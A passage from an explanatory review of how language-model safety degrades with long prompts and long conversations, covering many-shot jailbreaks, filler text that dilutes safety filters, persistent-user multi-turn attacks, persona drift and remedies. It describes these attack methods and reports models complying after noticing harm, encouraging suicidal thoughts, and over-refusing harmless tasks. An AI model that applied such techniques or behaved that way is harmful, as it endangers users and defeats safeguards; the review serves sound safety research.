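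Defenses can also be combined. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested further training together with input sanitization, which means cleaning up the prompt before the model processes it. Each helped somewhat, and together they made many-shot prompts significantly less effective. The models could still learn harmless tasks from examples and hold an ordinary conversation. That is encouraging, because Anil and colleagues had worried that a defense against harmful examples might damage in-context learning in general. (Panickssery worked on both studies.)

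### Models from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4 in a document called a system card. It reported that on the many-shot test from the 2024 study, the model acted on requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had almost exactly the same rate, so several generations of safety training had apparently brought little improvement on this test. The rate isn't comparable with the 61% for Claude 2.0, which came from one category of requests and a particular prompt length.

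A 25% rate for the model does not mean that a quarter of such attempts would succeed against the finished product. Ordinary chat apps don't let users insert invented assistant replies into the conversation history, though developers who connect to a model directly can. Anthropic also notes that its protections against the most serious harms include safeguards separate from the model.

According to *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Meta reported that further training had made Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot prompts. But Arora and colleagues found that enough examples could still bring back harmful behavior in the model's 8-billion-parameter version.

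System cards from 2026 describe more general progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. OpenAI tested the model without the extra filters it uses in its products. One test used a fixed set of hostile prompts, half of them from an attacking program not used in Astra's training. Another used attackers that could adjust their approach over several turns.

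Those results make it more likely, but don't prove, that Astra also resists many-shot prompts better. The card's section on jailbreaks has no separate many-shot test and doesn't show how the risk changes as the number of examples grows, so it's unclear whether the new training made each added example less effective or only increased the number needed for a jailbreak.

Progress against one kind of attack also doesn't guarantee progress against a related one. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly worse at resisting prompts that include the beginning of the assistant's reply. These prompts resemble many-shot jailbreaking in that the model continues from compliant text that it didn't write.

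## Long prompts with no bad examples in them

Examples of compliance can't explain every failure in a long prompt. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* identified context length as the main factor in how well many-shot prompts worked. If length alone can weaken refusals, harmless filler should weaken them too, and several teams have tested this.

### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

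In *When Refusals Fail*, Tsimur Hadeliya and colleagues studied agents, models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which all the tools are simulated, and included both harmless tasks and harmful ones, such as fraud and disinformation. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that a failure would be more likely to come from the filler than from the task.

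The filler was random tokens, passages of fiction, text on the subject of the task (mostly from Wikipedia), or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It came before or after the real task. A second model judged whether the agent had refused, and a scoring guide gave partial credit for each step the agent completed. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

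| Model | Maximum context (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks as filler grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
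| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the most tested |

There are two figures for Grok because Hadeliya and colleagues write in their abstract that its refusal rate fell to about 10%, but in their results that it halved, to about 40%. The rate clearly fell, but it isn't clear by how much.

GPT-4.1-nano appears to have become safer partly because it became worse at everything. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of what it had been. Without filler, it attempted about 95% of harmful tasks and, judging by the harmless ones, could do about 80% of the work, which gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. With 200,000 tokens of filler, it attempted about 60% and could do about 40% of the work, which gives 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or about a third of 0.76. If it had refused no more often than before, the loss of ability alone would still have halved the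 harmful work it completed, to 0.38.

Hadeliya and colleagues warn that the extra refusals may not be a sign of caution either. A later experiment in Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) makes this more plausible. Eliav gave models up to 512,000 tokens of an invented reference book and asked harmless questions about it. Refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% near the longest input each model could handle. GPT-4.1-nano's ability had already collapsed at 200,000 tokens, well short of its official limit. At 800,000 tokens it refused less often than at 200,000, even though its ability was still falling.

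Grok's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, while its ability held up until about 50,000. Between those lengths, it could in principle have done more harm than before, but its score on harmful tasks stayed close to its score without filler. By 200,000 tokens it couldn't complete even harmless tasks, so it hardly mattered whether it refused harmful ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only one of the four models for which the researchers report an increase in harmful work, with up to 50,000 tokens of filler.

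The kind of filler also affected how much harmful work GPT-4.1-nano completed. It completed the most with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, filler did less damage when it came before the task than after it, perhaps because this put the instructions closer to the point where the agent began to act.

A small share of refusals came after the agent had started work, when it might already have gathered information for a harmful purpose. Longer filler made these late refusals relatively more common, especially in Grok. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a newer benchmark of long agent tasks, scores harmful work, harmless work and unnecessary refusals separately. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% of the harmful tasks, but it completed only 72% of the harmless ones and had an unnecessary-refusal rate of 17%.

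### Harmful requests and long documents

Agents need many abilities besides refusing, so a simpler test is whether a model still refuses a plainly worded harmful request in the middle of a long, unrelated text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) included this test as a control condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, using old books as filler. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% without filler, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

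Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%, accounts for much of the decline. The other 14 models still averaged about 97% at the longest length. This is good evidence that length alone does little to most models' refusals when the request is explicit, at least up to 64,000 tokens. But the test was lenient. It counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request, so a model that overlooked the request also counted as safe. Given harmless requests in the same way, one model handled 95% of them correctly without filler and 75% at 64,000 tokens.

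In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found much larger declines when the documents were related to the request. Their benchmark has 1,543 cases, each pairing web documents averaging about 5,400 words with an instruction likely to produce an unsafe answer. They tested 16 models on the instructions with and without the documents. Adding the documents reduced the share of safe responses from 90% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 74% to 40% for GPT-4o, and from 74% to 13% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

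The comparison exaggerates the decline. With documents, Lu and colleagues ran each case twice, with the instruction before and after the text, and counted the model as safe only if both answers were safe. Without documents, they ran each case once. If the documents had no effect and the two answers were independent, this scoring alone would lower Haiku's rate from 90% to 81%, which is most of the decline they found. GPT-4o and Llama would both fall to about 55%, so the scoring doesn't fully explain their larger declines.

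The researchers tested whether the documents' content or length was responsible by comparing equal lengths of random words, unrelated documents and related documents, using 400 cases and four models. All four models were least safe with the related documents. The difference was large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but small for the two Llama models, which suggests that almost any added text weakened Llama's safety behavior.

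Another test, with 200 cases, varied the amount of related text while always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. Llama became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words, then hardly changed. It therefore seems that Llama was affected by the length of the text and GPT-4o by the presence of any relevant text. A request may seem more legitimate when it is framed as summarizing or rewriting a document than when it is made directly. These models date from 2024, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

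### Attention dilution

The usual explanation for an effect of prompt length is attention dilution, in which a smaller share of the model's attention goes to its instructions as other text is added.

A token's weight is e raised to the power of its attention score. Suppose an instruction has a weight of 100 and every other token has a weight of 1. Among 1,000 other tokens, the instruction gets 100 / 1,100, or about 9% of the attention. Among 100,000, it gets 100 / 100,100, or about 0.1%. Its share falls because the total weight of the other tokens grows, even though it still has 100 times the weight of any one of them.

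In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in a small model they had trained to find the document that answers a question. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 91% to 1%. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 96% with the smallest collection to 0.2% with the largest.

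Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute attention separately. Gollapudi and colleagues found that individual heads still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model named that document in its answer. Some of the necessary information was therefore still present in the heads, but too little of it reached the answer.

#### Why real models are less simple

The arithmetic assumes that scores stay the same as the text grows, but developers can multiply them by a factor that increases with length. In the example, the instruction scores about 4.6 and every other token scores 0. Doubling all the scores raises the instruction's weight from 100 to 10,000 and leaves the others at 1, so the instruction again gets 9% of the attention among 100,000 tokens. Gollapudi and colleagues raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20% by rescaling scores this way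 and limiting how many documents some layers attended to.

Rescaling also increases the weight of any other token with a high score. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right rescaling factor depends on how many tokens score close to the highest. A harmful request among recipes may need less rescaling than one among pages of similar requests.

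*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested dilution in safety filters, the separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and ran 15 filter configurations. On average, the filters caught 76% of the harmful passages in texts of about 250 words but only 25% in texts of about 32,000. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmless text, although length alone also had some effect.

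In the six filters examined more closely, the text became 128 times longer, but the harmful passage's share of attention fell only by a factor of three to five. A few attention heads supplied much of that attention. Artificially increasing these heads' attention to the passage raised the detection rate by up to 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same for randomly chosen heads didn't help. This shows that attention affects detection, but the gain is small compared with a loss of 51 points.

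The effect of dilution on a chatbot's own refusals is less clear. Filler can't dilute the safety training, because that is stored in the weights and attention is spread only over the text in the context. Filler could dilute a written safety instruction at the start of the context, or the harmful request. But in an ordinary chat the request comes last, and the agents in *When Refusals Fail* did better when filler came before the task.

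Long prompts can also cause problems that have little to do with finding the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. It also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question.

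Another possible cause is that safety training contains few long examples. *LongSafety* (2024), a separate project from Lu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, gave open models extra safety training for long contexts. Some then matched or beat commercial models on a test at 32,000 tokens. Half the test's task types were also in the training data, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Still, the result suggests that much of the weakness at this length comes from how models are trained, and that dilution doesn't make it inevitable.

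### The Fatigue Index

The index that Marwah and colleagues call the Fatigue Index treats falling attention to the prompt as one of three warning signs. A program calculates it repeatedly while a model is writing:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

Each letter is a penalty between 0 and 1. A is one minus the share of the last layer's attention that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt. E measures how far the model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) is outside a normal range of 3.8 to 5.0. D measures how far the model's internal state has moved since the end of the prompt, as a fraction of a fixed maximum.

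Suppose 10% of the attention still goes to the start of the prompt, so A is 0.90. The entropy has fallen to 1.9, halfway from the bottom of the normal range to zero, so E is 0.50. The internal state has moved half the maximum distance, so D is 0.50. The index is 0.36 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.66. An alert starts when the index reaches 0.50 and stops only when it drops to 0.40, so small changes around 0.50 don't repeatedly turn the alert on and off.

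The main experiments used one model with 2.7 billion parameters and 27,405 pieces of generated text. The index was good at identifying repetitive output. On one dataset, a text from the most repetitive quarter scored higher than one of the others about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. This was only about three percentage points better than entropy alone, which is part of the index and is usually low when a model repeats itself.

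Attention alone did worse than a random guess, at 31%. Less attention to the prompt tended to go with less repetition in this test, which is a problem for the idea that dilution causes the deterioration. Marwah and colleagues still give attention the largest weight because they think it matters most for following instructions, but a test of repetition can't show whether they are right. The index averaged about 0.82, far above the alert threshold, so an alert would be on for most of a typical text.

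In a comparison of nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, larger models did not consistently do better. Among models under 3 billion, those trained to follow instructions lost their normal uncertainty earlier than those without that training, but at 7 billion they lost it later. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 began repeating stock refusals, which the researchers call "safety fatigue." The index would count this model as badly fatigued, although its problem was refusing too much.

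None of the generated texts was longer than 120 tokens, so the experiments don't show what happens over hours of conversation. Marwah and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't mean an answer is harmful, and their summary for general readers describes "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy. The index may be useful for detecting repetitive text, but it provides no evidence that a model gets tired of refusing.

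### Failing to notice harm and complying anyway

A model may give a harmful answer because it failed to identify the harm, or it may identify the harm and comply anyway. The pharmacist knew the signature was missing, so a clearer form wouldn't have helped. It might have prevented the mistake if she had overlooked the missing signature on a crowded form.

Researchers can partly separate these failures inside a model. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that recognizing harm and refusing correspond to different patterns in a model's internal state, and that either pattern can be active without the other. The benchmark in the 2024 *LongSafety* project tests for the same distinction in a model's outputs, using multiple-choice answers designed to separate awareness of a danger from a safe response to it.

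The safety filters in *LongGuard* only had to label harmful content, so their failure was a failure to detect it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) found the same failure in three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a numbered list of sentences and asked which were harmful. As they added harmless sentences, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models still estimated roughly how many harmful sentences there were, but increasingly picked the wrong ones.

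Models have more trouble noticing a harmful aim when a text only implies it. For implied aims, Fu and colleagues found that the average share of safe responses fell from 55% without filler to 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Most of the risk was therefore present before they added any filler, but length increased it more than it did for explicit requests.

They also examined the written reasoning of one model, GPT-oss-20b, at 16,000 tokens. With the model set to reason briefly, 73% of its responses showed no recognition of the harm, 20% recognized it but complied anyway, and 7% were safe. With the longest reasoning, 13% showed no recognition, 10% recognized the harm but complied, and 76% were safe. The drop in unsafe responses came mostly from the model recognizing harm more often. Responses that recognized the harm but complied also became rarer, though they rose from about a fifth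 of the unsafe responses to more than two fifths. These categories are approximate because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what determined its answer.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports many cases in which recent computer-use agents noticed a risk and complied anyway. In one task, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is harmful by itself, and the user means no harm.

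Across the 450 tasks whose normal steps showed the agent both facts, the open models and several other leading ones took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. That range excludes agents built specifically for computer use. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The agents opened the relevant pages in at least 99.3% of runs in which the task required it, and they identified the harm when the researchers asked about those same pages. One DeepSeek model described the conflict in its reasoning in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs and went ahead anyway.

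Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. In three of the five configurations tested, the rate was low partly because the models did less overall, completing only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting had the best combination, taking the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and completing 84% of the harmless tasks.

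These tasks take only 10 to 12 steps at their shortest, so they don't test the effect of great length. They do show that a model may not stop even when it has been made to notice a danger. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the agents still often failed to act on them, at a slightly higher rate than before. The agents may therefore have trouble using information from the screen to make decisions, whether or not it concerns safety.

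## Long conversations with a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis studied a user who keeps asking after the model refuses, which the tests with filler did not include. They tested three open models (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B) on two harmful requests. One was for specialized medical advice that should come from a clinician, such as medication doses, and the other was for information about building weapons. A copy of the same model played the user, so neither side was more capable than the other. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier.

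For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis followed every branch of a tree. The assistant wrote two replies to the opening request, the user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on until the assistant's sixth reply. Each tree contained 2,048 conversations, and they built ten trees for each model and request. The number of branches doubles at every step, so for long conversations they instead sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request, each with 51 assistant replies.

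The table shows the share of replies that were safe. Salmani and Lewis count the user's messages as well as the assistant's, so they call the sixth reply depth 11 and the 51st depth 101.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
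| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged across the six rows, the safe share fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply and to 31% by the 51st, so about 70% of the drop came in the first six replies. These are rates for a single reply, so the decline isn't just the result of the model having more chances to reply unsafely. The starting rates are imprecise because ten trees contain only 20 first replies, but this imprecision can't explain such a large drop.

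### Milder messages, less safe replies

Salmani and Lewis also had Llama Guard classify the user's messages, to check whether the assistant's replies got worse because the user's messages became more harmful. Many of the early messages were unsafe. From about the 15th or 20th reply onward, roughly half or more were safe, yet the assistant's replies continued to get worse.

Milder messages did not lead to safer replies, as would be expected if each reply depended only on the latest message. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the earlier requests and the assistant's partial concessions, both of which stay in the context, make further compliance more likely.

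They are cautious about this result because a message can be harmless by itself and harmful in context. "Could you be more specific about the second step?" is an ordinary question unless the second step is part of building a weapon. The classifier's label also doesn't measure how effective a message is, and a polite follow-up may be harder to refuse than a blunt demand. The user was also a language model, so its messages may have become milder because, over the long conversation, it was losing track of its instructions to pursue the harmful goal.

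Salmani and Lewis didn't test a neutral conversation of equal length, in which the user chats about something harmless and makes the harmful request only at the end. If the models still refused in that test, the user's persistence would be a better explanation than length. Fu and colleagues found that most models refuse a plainly harmful request even when it is placed among 64,000 tokens of old books. This also suggests that length isn't the explanation, but they tested other models and didn't use conversations.

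The study has other limits. All three models are small by 2026 standards, and two requests can't show how common the decline is. The study also relies on one judge, which matters most for the medical questions, where the line between general information and unsafe advice is unclear. If the judge sees the whole exchange, the adversarial conversation might influence it too. Salmani and Lewis present the work as proof that such a decline can happen, and the results support that claim.

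Answers can also get worse when the user means no harm. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of safety for children, a model played a child asking follow-up questions. The quality of the answers often fell over the conversation, even for models that scored well on single questions. Telling the answering model the child's age made no significant difference to the worst drop. That drop probably overstates the decline, because the worst of several noisy scores will usually be lower than the first even without a trend.

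### Fading instructions

Researchers call a gradual change in a model's behavior over a conversation "drift." Some of the earliest measurements concern the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts at the start of the context. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might have instructions to reply in French and the other to be joyful.

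To measure drift without disturbing the conversation, they went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, and had the model answer again. A short program then scored the answer, for instance by checking whether it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from that copy's messages. The same thing may have happened to Salmani and Lewis's simulated user.

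Li and colleagues proposed, as a hypothesis, that the instructions lose influence because they receive less attention. In one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If added tokens were simply diluting attention, the share would have declined smoothly with each one. Artificially increasing attention to the system prompt helped the model follow it, which is some evidence that attention matters. But extra attention could help even if something else had caused the instructions to lose influence.

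The French experiment is better evidence about the safety rules companies write into system prompts than about trained refusals, because safety training is stored in the weights.

### Movement away from the assistant persona

Safety training also teaches a model to act as a particular character, the helpful and harmless assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models move from that character. The researchers had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. They recorded the models' internal states as they answered questions, then subtracted the average state for the roles from the average state for the ordinary assistant. This gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model's state is.

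The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing conversations. They moved much further from it when users talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed whether AI is self-aware. None of these users was attempting a jailbreak. Since coding conversations could run just as long, the subject seems to matter more than the number of turns.

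The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. So the model's position depended mostly on what the user had just written and much less on where the model had been before. This is hard to reconcile with Salmani and Lewis's suggestion that the decline builds up over the conversation. However, the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation, and a position on the axis isn't the same as compliance.

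To test whether a model's position on the axis affects safety, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make harmful behavior possible but not inevitable.

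### Does drift level off?

Drift might keep growing until a model stops following its instructions entirely, or it might settle at some level. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared the token probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that was given the same conversation and the original goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used, is zero when two models assign identical probabilities to the next token and rises as those probabilities differ more.

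In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline with a fixed goal. The divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

change by the next turn = a + b × current divergence

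When b is negative, the divergence tends to move toward −a/b, the level at which its expected change is zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so this level was 20.4.

Reminders of the goal lowered this level to 17.6. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, however, the level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes the reduction as consistent. The results for the simulated customers were more uniform, with reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reducing the average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models.

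The equation is weaker evidence for leveling off than it looks. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with each turn independent of the last, b would be −1, and three of the six fitted values are within 0.05 of that. For the smaller Llama with reminders, b was −2.44, which would mean swings that grow every turn instead of settling. These estimates are probably noisy because the conversations were short.

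The simpler finding, that divergence didn't keep growing over eight to ten turns, is more convincing. But GPT-4.1 read the same conversation, so this method would miss any drift that affected both models equally. Dongre and colleagues didn't test safety, which they list as future work. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the decline slowed after the sixth reply but hadn't stopped by the 51st.

Models can also lose accuracy over several turns even without pressure from the user. Philippe Laban and colleagues compared giving a model all the details of a task at once with spreading them over several messages. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, spreading them out reduced performance by 39% in the original study and by 33% in newer models. The tests covered six kinds of task, including coding, math and summarization. Some models lost only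 10% to 20% on Python programming. Laban suspects that the losses are larger in real use, because the simulated users in the tests never changed their minds.

The agents that became worse at harmful tasks show that a loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. But the loss of accuracy suggests that some of the trouble with long conversations comes from a general difficulty in combining information from many messages.

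### What developers report

OpenAI warned in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. The warning did not include a failure rate or the conversation length at which the problem appears. A spokesperson repeated the warning to Gizmodo for *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. In that lawsuit, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say that ChatGPT assisted in his suicide.

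The Decoder later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative, a 50% gain could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

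OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes two relevant tests. One uses conversations that reveal a harmful intent only when read as a whole, and Astra did significantly better on it than earlier models. The other is the test with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, which the model passes only if it stays safe in every attempt. Astra improved on this test too, against attackers that OpenAI hadn't used in its training.

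Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for both single messages and conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model's responses to single messages that might indicate risk were harmless 99.28% of the time. In conversations where another Claude model played the user, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in only 69% of cases, plus or minus 9 points.

Those two percentages measure different things. A conversation fails if even one reply is inappropriate, and a reply can be inappropriate without being harmful. If each reply independently had a 99.28% chance of being acceptable, 93% of ten-reply conversations would pass. The pass rate would fall to 69% only if the conversations had about 50 replies each. Policy experts also told the simulated users what to try, so the conversations were probably harder to handle than the single messages. The gap shows that a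 good score on single messages doesn't guarantee good behavior in a conversation, but it doesn't measure drift.

The 69% is for the model without a system prompt. With the system prompt from Anthropic's Claude.ai app, the rate was 90%. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the app's includes only runs in which the model reasoned before answering, while the other also includes runs without reasoning. In the child safety tests, the rate for conversations rose from 86% to 99% with the system prompt. Much of the finished product's safe behavior therefore seems to depend on written safety instructions, so it is important that their effect doesn't fade.

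Newer models don't always do better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations and somewhat worse on single harmful requests.

A long conversation can also make a model more careful, because it gives the model more to react to. In the child safety tests, Opus 5 gave too much detail when a user's purpose sounded innocent, but refused once later messages made a bad purpose clearer. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns developers may need to deal with.

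### Remedies

Training on long conversations is the most direct remedy, since most safety training uses short prompts. OpenAI's May 2026 changes included training ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that emerge gradually, and the improvements it reported suggest this helps. But a test that gives each conversation a single score can't show whether failures come late. Developers could show this by publishing the share of safe replies at each turn, as Salmani and Lewis did.

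Repeating the instructions requires no training. Li and colleagues tested repeating the system prompt before each of the user's messages and called it a strong method, though increasing attention to the prompt gave a better balance between following instructions and performing well. In Dongre and colleagues' customer simulations, another model rated how well the replies fitted the goal, and reminders raised its ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. In some cases, however, drift resumed a few turns later. Repetition also takes up space in the context.

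Another method changes the model's internal state while it runs. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrected the state whenever it fell below that minimum:

new state = h + v × max(τ − p, 0)

Here h is the current state, v is the unit vector along the axis, p is the state's position along the axis, and τ is the minimum the correction enforces for p. If τ is 5, the correction moves a state at p = 3 two units toward the assistant and leaves a state at p = 6 unchanged.

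The correction reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character, without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings using the same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. They also tried the correction on individual long conversations. In one, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress and eventually began to encourage suicidal thoughts, which the correction mitigated. The correction may help prevent drift, but a few case studies can't show how often it works in long conversations.

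A company can also decide when a chatbot should be more careful without relying on the chatbot's own judgment. Salmani and Lewis suggest software that detects when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful goal and adds up the risk across messages. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This is a sensible choice because Fu and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped a model recognize implied harm.

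#### Starting again, with or without a summary

A fresh conversation removes whatever in the old context was causing the problem. Laban and colleagues recommend starting one when a conversation goes wrong, ideally opening it with the model's summary of all the user's requests. This works well for someone who wants a correct spreadsheet, but a user who wants a harmful answer has no reason to start again once the model begins to comply, so the company would have to end the conversation.

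Starting a new chat can also make a model less safe, because it removes earlier warning signs. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and asks an ambiguous question about medication in the next, the model needs the context from the first chat to answer safely. OpenAI therefore introduced "safety summaries," short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They are usually accurate, but a model that relies on them will sometimes use incorrect information.

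A summary can also leave out a rule. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a long job not to email any clients without approval. After several hours, the software replaces the old messages with a summary. The summary lists the finished files and the emails waiting in the drafts folder, but not the rule about approval, so the agent sends the emails. It does this because the rule is no longer in its context, not because its attention to the rule has faded. A pharmacist taking over from a colleague could make the same kind of mistake if the handover note listed the drugs to release but didn't mention that a signature was missing.

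The software can prevent this by copying rules into the new context word for word instead of summarizing them. This is easy for a system prompt, which is stored separately, but harder for a rule that a user mentions in passing, because the software first has to identify it as a rule.

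## Whether refusing makes later refusals weaker

In a long conversation, a model's refusals accumulate alongside the user's arguments and any partial concessions, so if refusals weaken over many turns, that doesn't show what the earlier ones contributed. If refusing resembles using willpower, each refusal should weaken the next, but if the model learns from its context, each refusal should strengthen the next by serving as an example of how this assistant treats such requests.

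### Agents that begin with ordinary tasks

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested whether an agent's safety depends on how much work it has already done. The study used 400 harmful requests to agents with simulated tools, such as a bank account, an email inbox or a set of patient records. Before each harmful request, the agent completed 0 to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools, such as checking a balance. Another model then read the whole record and judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful action or intended to.

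All seven open models were safer after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after 20. Gemma-4-26B, the safest model at the start, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%. The models remained about as good at harmless tool use, so they hadn't become safer just by doing less.

This is evidence against the idea that work in general wears an AI model down. It is weaker evidence about depletion, because the resource model predicts a decline only after acts of self-control, and checking a balance doesn't require the agent to refuse anything.

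Sun and colleagues also kept the 20 ordinary requests but replaced the agent's work with short, agreeable replies such as "Sure, I can help." Llama-3.3-70B then behaved safely 86% of the time, compared with 62% after doing the tasks. The agreeable replies also made several other models use tools less, which can make an agent look safer than it is, but Llama used its tools almost as well as before. Examples of agreeing to harmless requests evidently don't have the same effect as examples of harmful compliance in many-shot jailbreaking.

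Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks bring out a more cautious "agent persona". As evidence, they show that the more tasks the model completes before a harmful request, the closer its internal state at that request is to the region associated with safe outcomes. This is a useful description of the change, but it doesn't establish that a persona causes it.

### A history of refusals

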